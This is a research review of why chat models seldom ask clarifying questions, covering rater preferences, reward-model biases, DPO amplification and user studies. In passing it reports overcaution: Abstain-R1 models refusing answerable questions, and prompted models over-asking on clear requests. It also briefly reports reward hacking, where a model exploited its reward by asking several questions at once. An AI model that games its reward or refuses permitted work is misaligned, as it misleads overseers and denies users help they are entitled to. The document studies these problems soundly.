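If raters caused the decline in follow-ups, they should tend to reject replies that ask questions. Few studies have people choose between a clarifying question and an answer. In the clearest one, a small test in *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA*, people preferred the question.

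For each of 100 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, three annotators chose between seeing the answers to every reading at once and answering a clarifying question to get the one answer that fitted. The majority chose the clarifying question for 59 items and the full list for 33, with no majority for the other 8. All three annotators agreed on the clarifying question for 23 items and on the list for 5, each with at most three readings. This makes sense because a longer list takes more effort to read.

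This result is compatible with the hypothesis about single-turn rating. Unlike a rater who sees only the first reply, the annotators knew the question would lead to the right answer. They also never compared a question with a single confident guess, which chat models usually offer.

Indirect evidence comes from the large collections of choices that developers use for training. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven of them. Their software learned the main ways in which paired replies differed, and a language model described each difference in words. They then estimated how each feature affected the chance of winning:

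Pr(reply A wins) = σ(*k* + *b* × *z* + *c* × *d*)

where *z* is how much more of the feature reply A has than reply B, *d* is the difference in word count, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Including *d* separates a taste for answers from a taste for length.

The next table shows the change, in percentage points, in a reply's chance of winning when it has each question-related feature. HH-RLHF contains people's choices between replies from Anthropic's models, and PRISM contains ratings of conversations about contentious topics. On LMArena, a public website, visitors vote between two models. The Reddit data comes from votes on comments that people wrote.

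| Collection | Feature of the reply | Change |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives advice directly, with no clarifying question | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Asks for clarification and gives no real information | +3 |
| HH-RLHF | Asks for clarification when the request is unclear | 0 |
| PRISM | Asks a follow-up to clarify or elaborate | −5 |
| LMArena | Answers immediately, with no clarifying question | −3 |
| LMArena | Asks questions or adds caveats before answering | −4 |
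| Reddit | Gives short, direct advice, with no request for clarification | +31 |
| Reddit | Asks the user no follow-up questions | −9 |

Movva and colleagues describe the HH-RLHF raters as consistently disliking clarifying questions, but their own features are less consistent. Direct advice gains 7 points, and asking for clarification while giving no information also gains 3. On LMArena, answering at once and asking first both lose a little, and only seven of the 22 features there were statistically significant. Reddit users reward short, direct advice but also comments that ask something. The feature descriptions contribute to this inconsistency, since the language model wrote each one after seeing only five pairs, and several mix questions with other traits.

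Another analysis of votes from the same website found that voters very slightly disliked questions. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, had a language model judge which of two replies showed more of a trait, then compared its judgments with 10,000 human votes. Their score runs from −1 to 1 and is closer to 0 when replies rarely differ on the trait. Ending with a follow-up question scored −0.03. If the replies differed on this in 30% of pairs, for example, voters would have picked the one that ended with a question in 45% of those pairs. The trait also covers polite closing offers, such as asking whether the user wants more examples, which are not clarifying questions.

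People dislike evasion much more than questions. Movva and colleagues found that replies that deflected or expressed uncertainty lost 14 points on HH-RLHF, while on LMArena cautious, noncommittal replies lost 21 and refusals lost 31. They warn that a model trained on HH-RLHF may learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty. It might then stop asking questions as a side effect, because a question also delays the answer.

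None of these figures separates ambiguous requests from clear ones. Raters are right to reject a clarifying question when the request is already clear, so the small average penalties could combine their dislike of needless questions with a liking for useful ones. Movva and colleagues also left out requests with objectively correct answers, so their results provide little evidence about factual questions like the one about football.

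### When raters disagree about the request

Raters who never consider a second interpretation of a request can still push a model toward guessing. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined pairs of replies on which human raters disagreed. These pairs made up 39% of the MultiPref dataset and 24% of HelpSteer2. In a hand-labelled sample, about a fifth of the disagreements involved an underspecified request.

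One request was "Pretend you are a postgresql server", a type of database software. In one reply, the model described itself as a robust and scalable server. In the other, the model displayed the prompt a real server would show and waited for a command. Each is a reasonable response to one reading of the request, and raters disagreed about which was better.

A split like this is a good sign that the model should ask, or at least cover both readings. But developers usually give the reward model only the majority's choice, which treats the split as a preference for one reading. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement.

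Standard reward models do not recover the lost information. The researchers tested whether the size of a reward model's preference could identify the pairs on which people were seriously divided. Six standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, where 0.5 is chance. Training on every rater's choice instead of only the majority's did not help by itself. Models that predicted a spread of scores for each reply did better, at 0.55 to 0.65. A standard reward model therefore gives the chat model little incentive to respond differently when a request divides people than when everybody reads it the same way.

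### What machine raters choose

Shaikh and colleagues suspected that UltraFeedback, the preference dataset they had used for Mistral, favored replies without questions. Questions appeared in 13.8% of its preferred replies and 18.4% of its rejected ones, a difference too large to be chance. But the preferences in UltraFeedback are synthetic, so this result is not direct evidence about human raters.

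The count also included every kind of question, such as a quiz the user had asked for, a rhetorical question in an essay or an offer of further help. Some rejected replies may have contained questions because a weaker model wrote them and rambled. To show that the machine rater disliked clarifying questions themselves, researchers would have to compare good ones with presumptuous answers to the same requests.

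*Diverging Preferences* comes closer to that test. The researchers took deliberately underspecified requests and sorted the replies into those that asked for clarification and those that answered under several readings. A language model scored each reply out of 10. Replies that covered several readings averaged 8.48, and clarifying replies averaged 6.94.

A score of 6.94 is not a harsh penalty, and the replies that scored better did not guess. A model trained on these scores would learn to hedge, in Herlihy and colleagues' sense of giving many conditional answers. Hedging can be better than asking when a request has two readings. We can't tell from this test how the same judge would have scored a single confident guess.

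The researchers also checked WildBench, a benchmark in which language models judge replies to real users' requests. Among the 50 requests most likely to divide people, they found eight that were underspecified. In six of these, one of the models asked for clarification, and that model lost five times. This is consistent with a bias against questions, but six cases from a set chosen for being divisive cannot establish one.

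Machine raters may also exaggerate human tastes. Two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo rated each pair of replies in MultiPref. Findeis and colleagues found that all the raters favoured the same traits, GPT-4 Turbo most strongly and the experts least. Their measure of the preference for longer replies was 0.30 to 0.32 for experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Findeis and colleagues suggest that machine raters may follow simpler rules than people do. A developer who replaces people with a model could therefore strengthen a mild bias.

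### The effect of length

Raters' preference for longer replies could make them seem to dislike questions. Clarifying questions are usually short, as they were in Herlihy and colleagues' film experiment. A rater who tends to pick the longer reply will reject many questions, even with no view on whether the model should ask.

On Findeis and colleagues' measure, longer replies scored 0.16 on LMArena, while ending with a question scored −0.03, much closer to zero. The machine judge's scores of 8.48 and 6.94 aren't adjusted for length either, and length could explain some or all of the gap between them, because a reply that works through several readings is bound to be longer than one that asks which reading is right.

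Length cannot fully explain the preference for direct advice, because its 7-point advantage on HH-RLHF remains after Movva and colleagues account for word count. Some developers also instruct raters not to reward length. Under the guidelines in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), raters should penalise unnecessary verbosity and choose the shorter of two otherwise tied replies.

Recent reward models may even have the opposite bias, against long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on school maths problems. Each problem had a correct solution of about 170 words, an incorrect one of about 180, and a padded version of the correct one of about 480. Padding the correct solution should not change how often an unbiased reward model prefers it to the incorrect one. The oldest of the five chose the correct solution more often when it was padded.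 Several newer ones chose it less often, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long right one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. A reward model like this would, if anything, favour a short question.

### Confident wording in reward models

The same reward models also penalised uncertainty. Fein and colleagues took answers to questions on general knowledge, reasoning and maths and added an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Ideally, a reward model would rank the four possible replies like this:

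correct ≥ correct but unsure ≥ wrong but unsure ≥ wrong

All five models reversed the end of this order, significantly preferring a direct wrong answer to the same answer with a hedge. When the researchers compared a hedged correct answer with a direct wrong one, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

The bias seems fairly superficial. Fein and colleagues compared the reward models' internal activity on hedged and direct answers and found the direction in which it differed. When they removed the activity along this direction, the bias shrank. The models then scored the direct version higher on questions where they had ranked the plain answers correctly, and the hedged version higher where they had not. The models evidently contained some information about when they were likely to be wrong, which the penalty on hedged wording had been masking.

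A chat model trained against such a reward model would learn to sound sure. That could discourage statements like "I'm assuming you mean soccer", which let the user see and correct a guess. The effect on clarifying questions is harder to predict, because a question like "Do you mean soccer or American football?" expresses no doubt about a fact and contains no answer to mark as right or wrong. The test questions also each had a single correct answer and no missing information, so a clarifying question would never have been appropriate. The hedging result makes a penalty on clarifying questions plausible, but researchers would have to score such questions to find out.

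### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Even a weak preference could matter a great deal if training amplifies it. The formula for direct preference optimization makes it possible to estimate by how much. Suppose a share *s* of raters prefer a certain answer to a certain question, and training continues until the model fits their choices exactly. Then

odds of answering after training = odds before × [*s* / (1 − *s*)]^(1/β)

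where β is the constant that sets how strongly the comparisons count. A common value for β is 0.1, which raises the ratio to the tenth power.

The 7-point effect on HH-RLHF corresponds to about 53.5% of raters choosing the direct answer when the replies are otherwise equal, a ratio of 1.15 to 1. The tenth power of that ratio is about 4, so training would divide the odds of asking by about 4. A model that asked half the time before training would ask 20% of the time afterwards, and one that asked 10% of the time would ask less than 3%. If 60% of raters preferred the direct answer, training would divide the odds by 58, and the model that had asked half the time would ask less than 2% of the time.

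The fourth claim in the hypothesis, that training turns a mild preference into a strong tendency, is sound in principle. In practice the effect can be much weaker, because developers stop training well before the model fits the choices exactly, and the model generalises across many different requests. DPO lowered the Llama models' clarification rate only from 2.24% to 2.11%, a difference of about one question in the whole test. Their training data combined HH-RLHF with Reddit votes and OpenAssistant. Reddit users seem to like follow-up questions more than HH-RLHF raters do, so the preferences may have partly cancelled out, a risk that Movva and colleagues raise for mixed data in general.

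By the same formula, if 60% of raters preferred the question, the model that had asked half the time would end up asking 98% of the time. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method for adding penalties during training when a model starts to exploit its reward. In a counselling task, one of the added penalties was for replies that overwhelm the person by asking two or more questions at once, presumably because such replies had been scoring well. This suggests that preference training can also encourage over-asking, at least in a setting where good replies often contain questions.

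### When a program checks the answer

In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a program rather than a rater scores the reply by comparing it with the known answer. If the model gets only one reply, a guess with probability *p* of being right gets an average reward of *p* and a question gets 0, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. The training problems also usually include all the information needed, so a question would be a mistake on almost all of them, and the model gets no practice in recognising the exceptions.

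Penalising wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs *L*, a guess earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, and a question that earns 0 is better when

*p* < *L* / (1 + *L*)

With *L* = 1, a model should still guess at 60/40 odds, because guessing earns 0.2 on average and asking earns 0. With *L* = 2, guessing earns −0.2 on average, so the model should ask.

A question can also earn reward indirectly, if a simulated user replies and the model then gives a better answer. In the training method of Li and colleagues, the standard reward measures how many words the final answer shares with the correct one, so a helpful question can raise it. Because that reward does not identify which turn improved the answer, they added a separate reward for how informative each question was, and a bonus for clarifying only when the request was ambiguous. The reward in *When and What to Ask* (2026) subtracts 2 points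 for answering too early and 0.8 for a question that misses every necessary detail, and gives 1 point for a question that covers them all.

Reward design can make a model too cautious as easily as not cautious enough. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained models on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions and rewarded them for declining the unanswerable ones and clarifying the problem. Without a penalty for declining answerable questions, the model did best on unanswerable ones, but it refused many more answerable ones and its accuracy on those dropped sharply. Subtracting a full point for each needless refusal restored most of the balance and worked better than subtracting half a point.

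The same paper reports that an off-the-shelf model, Qwen 2.5 7B, declined 47% of the unanswerable questions but gave an adequate clarification for only 2%. With a few examples in the prompt, it declined about as often but clarified 37%. The model could already explain what was wrong with many of the questions, so its low clarification rate without examples was at least partly due to its default behavior rather than a lack of ability.

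## How users respond when the assistant asks first

In most experiments, users prefer an assistant that asks questions first, as long as the questions are good. This is some evidence against the idea that models answer at once because people want them to. But users also check the answers of an assistant that asks first less carefully, and few of the experiments recreate the situation of someone who wants a quick answer.

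### Two questions before the answer

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use a chat assistant to make everyday decisions, such as buying earbuds, renting a flat or planning a night in New York. Each person worked through three of six scenarios. Half got an answer straight away, while the other half first answered two questions about their preferences, each with two options.

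Every scenario had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and a free choice. For example, a smart lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could choose to install it themselves or pay someone else. The assistant asked about the free choice in two of the three parts and followed the participant's replies. For the remaining part, it picked an option at random.

The researchers prepared the answers in advance. Each participant saw three, two of which contained a planted error that broke one fixed requirement. For example, someone who wanted to fit the lock personally might get a plan for doing so that included a mounting bracket that took two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen beside the answer, so participants could find the error by comparing the two. They then either accepted the answer unchanged or marked the parts they wanted changed and wrote a request.

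| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Assistant understood what mattered to me (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Needed to double-check the answers (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

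Only 17% of users who answered questions agreed that doing so took extra effort. However, Zheng and colleagues cite work by Jung and colleagues (2026) in which clarifying questions raised users' trust but could also require more mental effort.

The gain in satisfaction is small, and the comparison favours questions, because the assistant that didn't ask chose every option at random. With two options in each of three parts, a random answer matches all of a person's preferences one time in eight, or one time in two if questions have settled two of the parts. A real model would guess the more popular options and do better than one in eight. Although the options were random, participants accepted 61% of the correct answers that came without questions. Many of them must have accepted an option they would not have picked themselves, so a wrong guess about a preference often did little harm.

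### Why users accepted more errors

Being asked questions first made participants more willing to accept any answer. Acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for correct answers and 13 for faulty ones, so participants in both groups told good answers from bad about equally well.

Some of the extra acceptance of faulty answers in the group that was asked questions also reflects fewer requests based on preferences, rather than missed errors. A participant could reject a faulty hotel plan just because they preferred a livelier street. Such requests followed 18% of the faulty answers in the group without questions and about 11% in the group with them. Participants named the planted error in 38% of the faulty answers without questions and 30% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

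Where the error occurred made a clearer difference.

| Location of the error | Whole answer accepted | Faulty part accepted | Error named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any part, no questions asked | 39% | 57% | 38% |
| Part the assistant had not asked about | 43% | 59% | 37% |
| Part the assistant had asked about | 60% | 72% | 23% |

When the error was in a part the assistant had not asked about, participants caught it about as often as people who had answered no questions. Nearly all the additional errors they accepted were in the parts they had discussed. They may have skimmed those parts and read the remaining one as closely as anyone else.

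Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. Answering a question and seeing the reply reflected in the plan is a form of grounding, and it may leave people feeling that the matter is settled. Alternatively, a paragraph that follows someone's choice may look right to them because it suits them. For example, someone who wanted to fit the lock sees that the plan has them fitting it, and doesn't notice the late bracket. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the assistant tailored the same parts it asked about. Testing an assistant that already knew the user's preferences, and so could tailor its answer without asking, would help to separate them.

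The experiment also fixed the number of errors, so asking could not reduce it. In real use, a question may well prevent some errors. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 answers are faulty. At the acceptance rates in the experiment, users would accept 39 of the faulty answers if the assistant didn't ask questions and 52 if it asked first. Asking would have to cut the number of faulty answers by a quarter, from 100 to 75, for users to accept no more of them than they would without questions.

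Relying on users to catch mistakes is a weak safeguard whether or not the assistant asks first. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement and only one identified a factual error, which required checking the sources. The researchers left factual errors out of the main study because so few people would have found them.

### People with health questions of their own

In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Google researchers Sayres, Hao and colleagues studied people who brought their own health questions. They ran three sets of interviews with 33 people, then a comparison study with 130.

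The first set of interviews came closest to testing whether people mind waiting. Ten people with unexplained symptoms tried two assistants. One answered immediately and then asked questions, while the other was instructed to ask at least four questions before answering. Eight people preferred the assistant that asked first. One participant said it inspired confidence "that it wants to know more before jumping right into an answer". The sample was very small, though, and most people with an unexplained symptom would expect a doctor to ask them questions too.

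The second set covered a wider range of questions, including how to treat a condition the person already knew about. Six people preferred an assistant that both answered and asked questions, and three preferred ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those three mostly felt their question didn't need narrowing and the ordinary model's answer was comprehensive.

Only one person in this second set directly answered the assistant's questions. The assistant's replies were long and the questions sometimes came in the middle, so people overlooked them or took them as rhetorical. A good question can therefore go unanswered because of where it appears, and counting the questions in a model's replies can overstate how much clarification happens.

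The researchers responded by changing the layout. One version put the questions directly below the answer, and another put the conversation and questions on the left and the best answer so far in a separate column on the right. Six people preferred two columns and four preferred one. Some of those four found it simpler to have the answer below the question they had typed. Nobody liked having the right-hand answer hidden behind a button. People were willing to answer questions, but they wanted to see a provisional answer while they did.

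In the final study, 130 people spent at least three minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One was the context-seeking version, which had two columns and always kept the answer visible, and the other was ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash in one column. In the conversations that participants shared, the context-seeking version asked a clarifying question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for ordinary Gemini.

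When participants compared the two assistants directly, they preferred the one that sought context for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, how well it tailored its replies and how well it understood their goals. The comparison on question relevance was lopsided, since the ordinary model seldom asked anything. Participants had no clear preference on ease of use or efficiency, or on which assistant they would choose for a future topic. However, they rated the assistant that sought context higher for efficiency when they scored each one separately.

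The design limits what we can conclude about asking first. The assistants differed in both behaviour and layout, and Sayres and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. The assistant that users preferred also always gave an answer straight away and improved it as they replied, so the larger study shows that people like questions alongside an answer. The evidence that they will wait for an answer comes from the first ten interviews.

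The effect also varied with the type of request. People asking about the cause of a symptom exchanged more turns with the assistant that sought context than with the other one (an average of 5.0 versus 3.3). People with other questions exchanged slightly fewer turns with it (3.4 versus 4.4), though that difference could be due to chance.

Asking questions first can also improve the diagnosis itself. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five agents that discussed their symptoms. Agents that interviewed users before offering a diagnosis performed substantially better than one that let the user lead the conversation. The researchers relied on users' own reports of what turned out to be wrong with them, but the study is far larger than the others and suggests that people who feel better served after being asked questions may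 actually be better served.

### Good and poor questions in search

Search engines provide evidence from people who were not taking part in a study. Microsoft's Bing sometimes shows a clarifying question above its results, with up to five answers to click. Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020) analysed 74.6 million of these displays in *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*. Specific questions, such as "Who are you shopping for?", drew several times as many clicks as some of the more general ones. "What would you like to know about…?" was among the most common questions but did relatively badly.

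Users also clicked less than half as often when their query had several meanings as when it had one meaning with several aspects. The researchers suggest this is because one meaning usually dominates and the top results already cover it. In that case, a guess is probably right and a question is not worth asking.

In sessions where users clicked on an answer to a clarifying question from Bing, signs of dissatisfaction (leaving a result quickly or rewording the search within a few minutes) were 16.6% less common than in Bing as a whole. But these users chose to engage with the question, and for many queries Bing never asked one, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

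As *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) points out, a web searcher can skip a clarifying question and go straight to the results. A chat user whose model replies only with a question has nothing else to read. A question that searchers ignore could therefore irritate a chat user. Google's two-column layout avoids this problem because the user can read the answer and ignore the questions.

In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues compared good and poor questions in a controlled study. They paid 89 people to complete assigned search tasks, such as gathering information for a trip to Bellevue, Washington. A good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", while a poor one asked what the person wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York.

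| Questions shown | Satisfaction (out of 5) | Correct results found | Session length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 1.9 | 67 seconds |
| Poor ones only | 3.00 | 2.2 | 69 seconds |
| Middling ones only | 3.63 | 1.6 | 56 seconds |
| Good ones only | 3.65 | 3.0 | 90 seconds |

Good questions made searches take longer, but they helped people find more in total and slightly more per second. When the system showed a question with every search, whatever its quality, satisfaction was between 3.17 and 3.32, no better than with no questions. These scores are rough, because individual ratings varied widely and the researchers report no significance tests for them.

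*Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, reached similar conclusions about good and poor questions but not about middling ones. It found that both poor and middling questions were harmful, and that it may be better not to ask them. The table suggests how both findings about middling questions could arise. People who saw only middling questions found fewer correct results than people who saw none, yet they were about as satisfied as those who saw good ones, perhaps because people who stop early don't know what they have missed.

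### How many questions people will answer

People will answer more questions than a chat model usually asks if they can see that the answers help. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) asked paid participants to read about a product and then find it again using a system that asked yes-or-no questions about the product's features. After every reply, the system showed the sixteen most likely products, and participants could stop at any time. The system silently corrected wrong replies for one group and used the other group's replies as given.

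| | Wrong replies corrected | Replies used as given |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per product (median) | 7 | 14 |
| Stopped because they had found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

A typical reply took four or five seconds, and 98% of the first group called the questions easy. People in the second group answered twice as many questions without giving up sooner, but the system took longer to find the product, and many more of them ended up tired or annoyed. Limiting the number of questions would have addressed only part of the problem, because the later questions were also less useful.

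Participants gave wrong replies 12% to 17% of the time and were unsure in roughly another 10% of cases, although they had read the product description shortly before. Simulated users who always know what they want therefore make questions look more useful than they are. Asking can still be the better choice. In the football example, asking leads to a right answer 90% of the time and carries a penalty of 0.1, for a score of 0.8. If misleading replies spoiled 15% of those right answers, the score would fall to 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1, or about 0.67, which is still higher than the 0.6 for guessing at 60/40 odds.

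Users also react to how an assistant groups its questions. *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) describes an agent that interviewed patients about their memory and daily life. Some patients complained of repetitive or jumbled questions, and one wanted the agent to break up questions that came two or three at a time. Putting every question in one message, as Dutta and colleagues' more careful prompt required, reduces the number of turns but may make the message harder to answer.

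### Paid participants and people in a hurry

Most of these experiments removed time pressure, the main reason for wanting an immediate answer. Zheng and colleagues made participants wait at least 20 seconds before moving on from an answer, and Sayres and colleagues asked participants to spend at least three minutes with each assistant, so a quick answer did little to help anyone finish sooner. Participants who abandon a paid study also lose the payment, whereas ordinary users who dislike a question can close the chat or open a different one.

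The participants in *Is That Clear?* did not write their own requests. They pressed a button to send a prepared message about a decision that would not affect them. This may have made them more patient with questions, because they had not come with an answer in mind, but also less careful, because they had nothing at stake. Less careful participants could have accepted faulty answers too often. Both groups faced the same artificial situation, though, so the difference between their acceptance rates is more trustworthy than either rate.

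The health studies are more realistic because people asked about their own bodies. But people also expect to be questioned about their health and have a strong reason to answer, so the results probably carry over better to tax or legal problems than to questions about football players' salaries.

Companies that run chat services could run a live experiment to find out how impatient users are. The service would respond to each ambiguous request with either a question or a guess, chosen at random, then record how many people left, how many had to correct the answer and how many came back the next day.

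### Whether users and raters want different things

The users in these studies liked questions somewhat more than the raters behind the training data did. Timing could explain the difference even if both groups have the same tastes, because the users judged the questions after seeing what their replies led to, while raters in single-turn rating judge a question before anyone has answered it.

User preferences can explain why a model answers at once when one reading of a request is much more likely than the others, since Bing's users mostly ignored questions in such cases. But they don't explain why a model, without asking questions first, gives a full answer to someone with a vague symptom. People in that position preferred to be asked, and the ordinary Gemini model seldom asked them anything.

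Developers could train models on users' satisfaction at the end of a conversation instead of on ratings of single replies, so that useful questions get credit for the answers they make possible. But participants in *Is That Clear?* were more satisfied while accepting more faulty answers, and people who saw middling questions during a search were content with fewer correct results. A model trained on satisfaction alone could learn to ask questions because they make users feel understood, even when the replies change nothing. To prevent that, developers would also have to score whether the final answer met the user's requirements, which the user may not have checked.

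## Training and prompting models to ask

If models answer too early because raters judge single replies, judging replies differently should make the same model ask more often. Several research groups have trained models this way, so their results are evidence about the causes of premature closure as well as the remedies. Over-asking matters in all of these results, because a model can avoid answering too early by questioning every request.

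### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ask. In *CLAM*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022) tried this on two versions of GPT-3, which preceded ChatGPT. They made trivia questions vague, for example by changing "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" to "Where in England was she born?" Even when told to ask about ambiguous questions, the model rarely did.

Splitting the job into steps worked better. The researchers first showed the model some labelled examples and had it judge whether a new question was ambiguous. If the model judged that it was, they added a phrase introducing a clarifying question, which the model only had to complete. Forcing the model to ask every time also helped with vague requests, but it lost points on clear ones, because the researchers took a fifth off the score for a right answer if the model had asked a question first.

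These old models are still useful evidence because neither had been through RLHF, so RLHF can't be the only reason models answer when they could ask. One had only been pretrained, and the other had also learned to imitate replies that people wrote. Kuhn and colleagues conjecture that the training text contained few dialogues with clarifying questions, but they did not test this.

Later models ask more readily, but often about the wrong requests. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B as a shop assistant. A customer refers to an item, as in "What size is that jacket?", and the model gets a list of every item the customer could mean. It can ask up to three questions, each about one feature, such as the item's brand or position in the shop. It earns 1 point for picking the right item, and loses 1 for a wrong item and 0.1 for each question. About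 two thirds of the 2,483 test requests were clear.

| Instructions to the model | Asked about clear requests | Asked about ambiguous requests | Right item | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0% | 0% | 79% | 0.58 |
| None about asking | 52% | 26% | 78% | 0.49 |
| Reason about ambiguity, then ask or answer | 79% | 84% | 86% | 0.52 |
| Ask only if confidence is low | 0% | 60% | 85% | 0.65 |
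| Ask one question every time | 100% | 100% | 89% | 0.68 |

With no instructions about asking, the model asked customers questions twice as often when the request was clear as when it was unclear. Most of these questions were offers, such as whether to add the item to the cart, and few sought clarification, so simply counting questions would have been very misleading. When the model reasoned about ambiguity before responding, it asked nearly every customer questions, averaging 1.9 per request, and scored lower than if it had never asked.

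Asking one question every time scored highest, but only because the penalty for each question was small in this test. Asking raised the share of right items by 10 percentage points, which added 0.2 points per request, and the question subtracted 0.1. If the penalty had been more than 0.2, asking every time would have scored lower than answering immediately.

Li and colleagues saw similar behaviour with questions about financial tables. When Qwen 2.5 7B could choose between asking and answering, it asked about 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones. When the prompt made it ask first every time, the average overlap between its answers and the correct ones fell from 0.31 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1.

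Prompting can easily make a model ask more questions, but it seldom makes the model good at judging which requests need them. The medical safety prompt was similarly limited, because it made models more careful mainly by having them refer patients elsewhere.

### Judging a question by what happens next

Zhang and colleagues changed the judging itself. Their method keeps direct preference optimization but chooses the preferred reply by simulating one more exchange with the user. It works like this:

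1. For each request, the model drafts six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. The software creates one simulated user for each answer that human annotators had accepted. Each user replies to each clarifying question according to the answer they are looking for.
3. A second model reads the request, the question and the user's reply, and gives a final answer.
4. A clarifying question scores the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. A direct answer scores the share of users it already satisfies.
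5. The software ranks the replies by score. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.
6. Training makes the higher-ranked replies more likely.

In symbols, for *k* users who want the answers *y*₁ to *y*ₖ and receive the final answers *z*₁ to *z*ₖ,

score = (1/*k*) Σᵢ [*z*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ]

where the bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they do not. Suppose one user means soccer and another means American football. Naming Cristiano Ronaldo scores 0.5, and asking which sport they mean scores 1 if the second model then knows both answers. Asking whether they want this year's figures or last year's would still leave one user with the wrong sport, so it would score at most 0.5. It would then lose to the direct answer on the tie rule.

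The tie rule discourages useless questions but does little to prevent over-asking, because every accepted answer gets equal weight, however many people would want it. With a 95/5 split between the two sports, guessing soccer still scores 0.5 instead of 0.95, so asking scores much higher than guessing. Under the decision rule, asking would usually not be worth it. A model trained on these labels could learn to ask about readings that hardly anyone intends.

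To compare their labels with ordinary ones, Zhang and colleagues trained two versions of each model, both of which always ask a question. Both versions learned from the same drafted questions, ranked for one by an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences and for the other by the simulated outcomes. The table shows F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how well the final answers match the accepted ones, first with single-turn labels and then with two-turn labels.

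| Base model | All requests | Ambiguous requests | Clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28.3 → 32.8 | 25.7 → 28.2 | 31.0 → 38.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.9 → 36.5 | 26.7 → 31.7 | 36.2 → 42.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 29.5 → 33.9 | 25.7 → 28.6 | 33.9 → 40.7 |

The overall gain is about 4 to 5 points. The two versions differed only in their labels, so the way of judging questions affected which questions the models learned to ask. It could not have affected how often they asked, because both versions always asked.

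The gain is also larger for clear requests, where there should be nothing to clarify. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model recover correct answers in general. Another possible explanation is that the simulated users gave hints. They knew the correct answers, and although the software discarded replies that contained the answer, other replies could still narrow the possibilities. Someone who asks a factual question because they don't know the answer can't give such hints.

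A third set of models could either ask or answer. Before preference training, the Llama 2 version asked a clarifying question on about 12% of requests, Llama 3 on about 40% and Gemma on 43%. Training on two-turn labels, which are based on outcomes, raised these rates to 56%, 57% and 61%, so such labels can make a model ask more. But no matching version was trained on single-turn labels, so the experiment does not show that those labels would have made the models ask less.

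The paper reports a gain of 3 points over existing methods in deciding when to ask. Llama 2 scored 61.9%, compared with 60.1% and 57.7% for two earlier methods and 55.4% for asking equally often but at random. The score credits a direct answer when the request is clear and the answer is right. The model's judgments of which requests were ambiguous matched people's labels only 53.7% of the time, barely more than the 52.1% for random choices. Zhang and colleagues argue that the model avoids asking about an ambiguous request when it could not use the reply, which is reasonable if it doesn't know the answer under any reading.

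### Looking several turns ahead

Some tasks take more than one clarifying question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer conversations about writing documents, programming and maths. After each draft reply, GPT-4o-mini plays the user and the conversation continues for a few turns. The reply's reward is the average, over several such continuations, of

*R* = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

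The task score measures the final result, such as whether a program passes its tests. The middle term penalizes long conversations, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. A language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1.

On the document task, the researchers also trained a version whose reward had the same components but no simulated turns after the reply. Training with simulated turns generally led to better documents, shorter conversations and more interactivity. Comparing these two versions is a cleaner test of single-turn rating than comparing with an untrained model, because they differed in how far the reward looked ahead. The results still don't show how often the models would ask questions, since interactivity also covers things like suggestions.

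The training increased the model's interactivity more than it improved its results. On documents, the trained model scored 92 out of 100 for interactivity, compared with 62 for the original Llama 3.1 8B with a prompt that encouraged questions. The similarity between the finished document and the intended one rose only from 35.0 to 36.8 out of 100, and accuracy in maths rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. The prompted model sometimes asked for clarification when it already had enough information.

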